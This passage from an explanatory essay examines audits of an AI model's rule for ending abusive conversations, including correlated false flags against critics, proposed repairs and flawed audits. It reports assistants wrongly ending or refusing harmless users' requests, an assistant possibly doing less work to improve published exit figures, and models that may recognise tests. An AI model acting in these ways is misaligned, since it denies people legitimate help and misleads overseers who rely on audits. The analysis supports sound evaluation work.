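| Critics' share of endings | | 24% | Less than 0.1% | 16% |

Waiting for three flags still helps a good deal, because it lets 384 of the 600 critics keep their conversations while allowing only 88 more abusive conversations to continue. But it doesn't make the rule any fairer to critics relative to other harmless users. Critics are 30 times as likely as those users to lose the conversation, whether the rule acts at one flag (3% against 0.1%) or at three (1.08% against 0.036%).

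### Why one user's errors repeat

A false flag usually has a cause, which is often still present in the next message. A tenant who writes in African American English or in capital letters will probably go on doing so. The grievance also stays the same, so the tenant keeps describing the authority in the same words and repeating the same quotations from its staff. If the assistant judges the whole conversation, its earlier warning may also make the next message look like defiance. A person who has just received an undeserved warning may well become ruder.

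The 216 endings could also occur without any change in behaviour during the conversation. Suppose the detector never flags 19,000 of the 20,000 critics, but flags the other 1,000 on 60% of their messages because of how they write. The average flag rate is still 3%. Each of the 1,000 has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, chance of three flags in a row, which again produces 216 endings. The rule looks much worse in this case, because a small group loses more than a fifth of its conversations while the average critic seems fairly safe. If that group consists mostly of speakers of one dialect, the audit will find it only by varying dialect.

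Published evidence on how errors repeat is indirect. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, continued conversations in which a model's first reply had broken one of the test's requirements. At each of the next three turns, about 68% of replies broke the same requirement. This only shows that a model's mistakes can persist within one conversation, because the test measured bad replies rather than false flags and another model played the user. A more relevant result comes from the study by Ensign and colleagues, in which Qwen confirmed nearly all its own mistaken exits.

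For this reason, a second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. Ensign and colleagues had more success catching Qwen's mistakes when they stopped asking whether it was sure and put narrow questions to a separate classifier, such as whether the user's latest message asked for a translation. They didn't consider this good enough for a real product, but a company could still use the idea to check whether the user is requesting help with a complaint before the assistant ends a conversation. It can also measure the correlation in its own audit by counting how often a false flag is followed by another on the next message.

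### What each repair prevents and costs

A target condition limits the rule to abuse aimed at the assistant, as in Anthropic's rule. It is the most direct repair for the tenant in message A, but it depends on the assistant identifying the target correctly. In Zhang's Reddit sample, people and the model identified different targets for about a third of the posts that both labelled toxic. A check that failed that often would still reduce the 600 lost critics to about 200. The condition has little downside, though an abusive user might escape the rule by pretending to complain about someone else. It helps less with message B, or on an institution's own complaint line.

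Requiring abuse to persist before the assistant disengages protects users who swear once, but it also exposes the assistant, or the employee reading the chat, to more abuse. On a complaint line, the rule should count insults but not repeated complaints, because people whose complaints go unanswered have to repeat them. Credible threats need a separate process that refers them to a human, even when they appear in the first message.

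A specific warning, such as "I'll keep working on this, but please stop calling me names. Your complaint about the hearing date is fine", shows the user what to change and what can stay. A vague one, such as "Please keep this conversation respectful", leaves the user to guess, and a cautious person may remove the accusation to be safe. Warnings are mistaken more often than exits. If the first flag in a conversation led to a warning, 1,579 of the 2,479 warnings across the million conversations (64%) would go to people who had not been abusive. The wording should therefore acknowledge that the warning may be mistaken and invite the user to correct it.

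Finishing the task first means that the assistant drafts the letter, or registers the complaint and gives a reference number, before it considers leaving. This repair reduces the harm of each wrong exit, which can matter more than reducing the number of wrong exits. In the earlier complaint-line example, leaving required 90% certainty of abuse, but after three correlated flags the chance that the user is abusive is only about 59%. If the complaint is already on record and the harm of a wrong exit falls to the same size as the benefit of a correct one, the threshold drops to 50%. The drawback is that the assistant has to send an abusive user at least one more reply. The repair doesn't help when the task would take many more messages, or with user C, who has no task to finish.

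A timeout pauses a conversation instead of closing it. Ensign and colleagues suggest that a timeout could apply to a single chat first and to the whole account only later. They also suggest letting the model skip a reply while the chat stays open, and answer again once the user calms down or changes the subject. Either option preserves the record of the dispute. But a one-hour pause is serious for someone with a midnight deadline, and on a complaint line an unexplained silence would look like an authority ignoring its tenants. A timeout there should come with another way to submit the complaint.

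Human appeal can correct errors that the other repairs miss, especially mistaken suspensions. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans) and overturned 42,000 bans (about 11% of appeals). Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals (about 4%) for the second half of 2024. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean more mistaken bans, more careful reviews or a different mix of cases.

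None of these percentages is an error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Many were probably spammers who knew why they had lost the account, but some may have been people who gave up. If 3.5% of the 600 critics in the example appealed, a reviewer would hear from 21 of them. Appeals are also slow and need paid staff, so they suit bans better than closed chats. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* offers an appeal form to people who believe they have wrongly lost an account. It also lets individual users banned under the usage policy log in to export their data, so a tenant is less likely to lose the dates and drafts of a dispute.

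Published counts let outsiders see whether the other repairs work, though they don't prevent suppression by themselves. Anthropic's transparency page has no figure for conversations that Claude ended. A useful report would give the number of warnings and endings, the trigger and broad topic for each, and the share of a random sample that human reviewers judged mistaken. Figures for topics with very few endings might identify someone, so the company would have to group those topics.

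A single overall error rate would harm critics by hiding how often the rule wrongly cuts them off. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, and attributed this partly to how few users ask politically slanted questions. Similarly, the company in the example could truthfully announce that its one-flag rule wrongly ended only 0.16% of conversations, even though the rate for people angry at institutions was 3%.

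The repairs can also undermine each other. A company that publishes how often its assistant ends conversations has a reason to reduce that number, and the easiest way is to have the assistant stay in the conversation but do less work. After any change, the tester should repeat the whole audit, including the scores for softened drafts and unfinished tasks. The tester should use newly written messages, because developers may have adjusted the assistant until it passed the old ones.

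### How a bad audit misleads

Suppose a company sends its assistant 40 rude messages about each target, one message per conversation, through the developer interface. The assistant ends no conversations, and a language model grading the replies rates nearly all of them helpful. The company then announces that its rule doesn't affect critics.

Forty conversations are far too few, because if the true ending rate were 3%, the company would still have about a 30% chance of seeing no endings. The SPICE study also used about 40 trials for each combination. One model was willing to continue in none of 40 trials after abuse, but the study's estimate still allowed for a true rate of willingness of up to 8.6%.

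This audit couldn't test the rule, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The audit sent only one message per conversation, but the rule requires persistence before it ends a conversation. The developer interface may not include the exit feature either. The grader may also have counted a sympathetic acknowledgement as help.

The choice of test cases can be just as misleading. In Anthropic's audit, where most requests concerned US politics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and refused 3% of requests. In the Oversight Board's test, the same model refused 59% of requests to criticise authorities in restrictive countries. The tests used different requests and instructions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

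The assistant may also recognise that it is being tested. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 raised this possibility, for example by suggesting that the user might want to see if it would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic. Among the four companies whose models showed partiality, each company's newest model showed the least. The newer models may really be less partial, or they may be better at detecting a test. A company can check by having people review a random sample of real conversations that the assistant ended, with privacy safeguards, and comparing the results with the audit's.

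A careless critic can get the opposite result just as easily. If the complaint about the authority names its director but the complaint about the neighbour names nobody, an assistant that is cautious about named people will seem to protect officials. If the critic makes ten comparisons and publishes only the one that reached significance, that result may be due to chance. If the critic publishes the full scripts and every comparison, the company or anyone else can rerun the same messages without the name.
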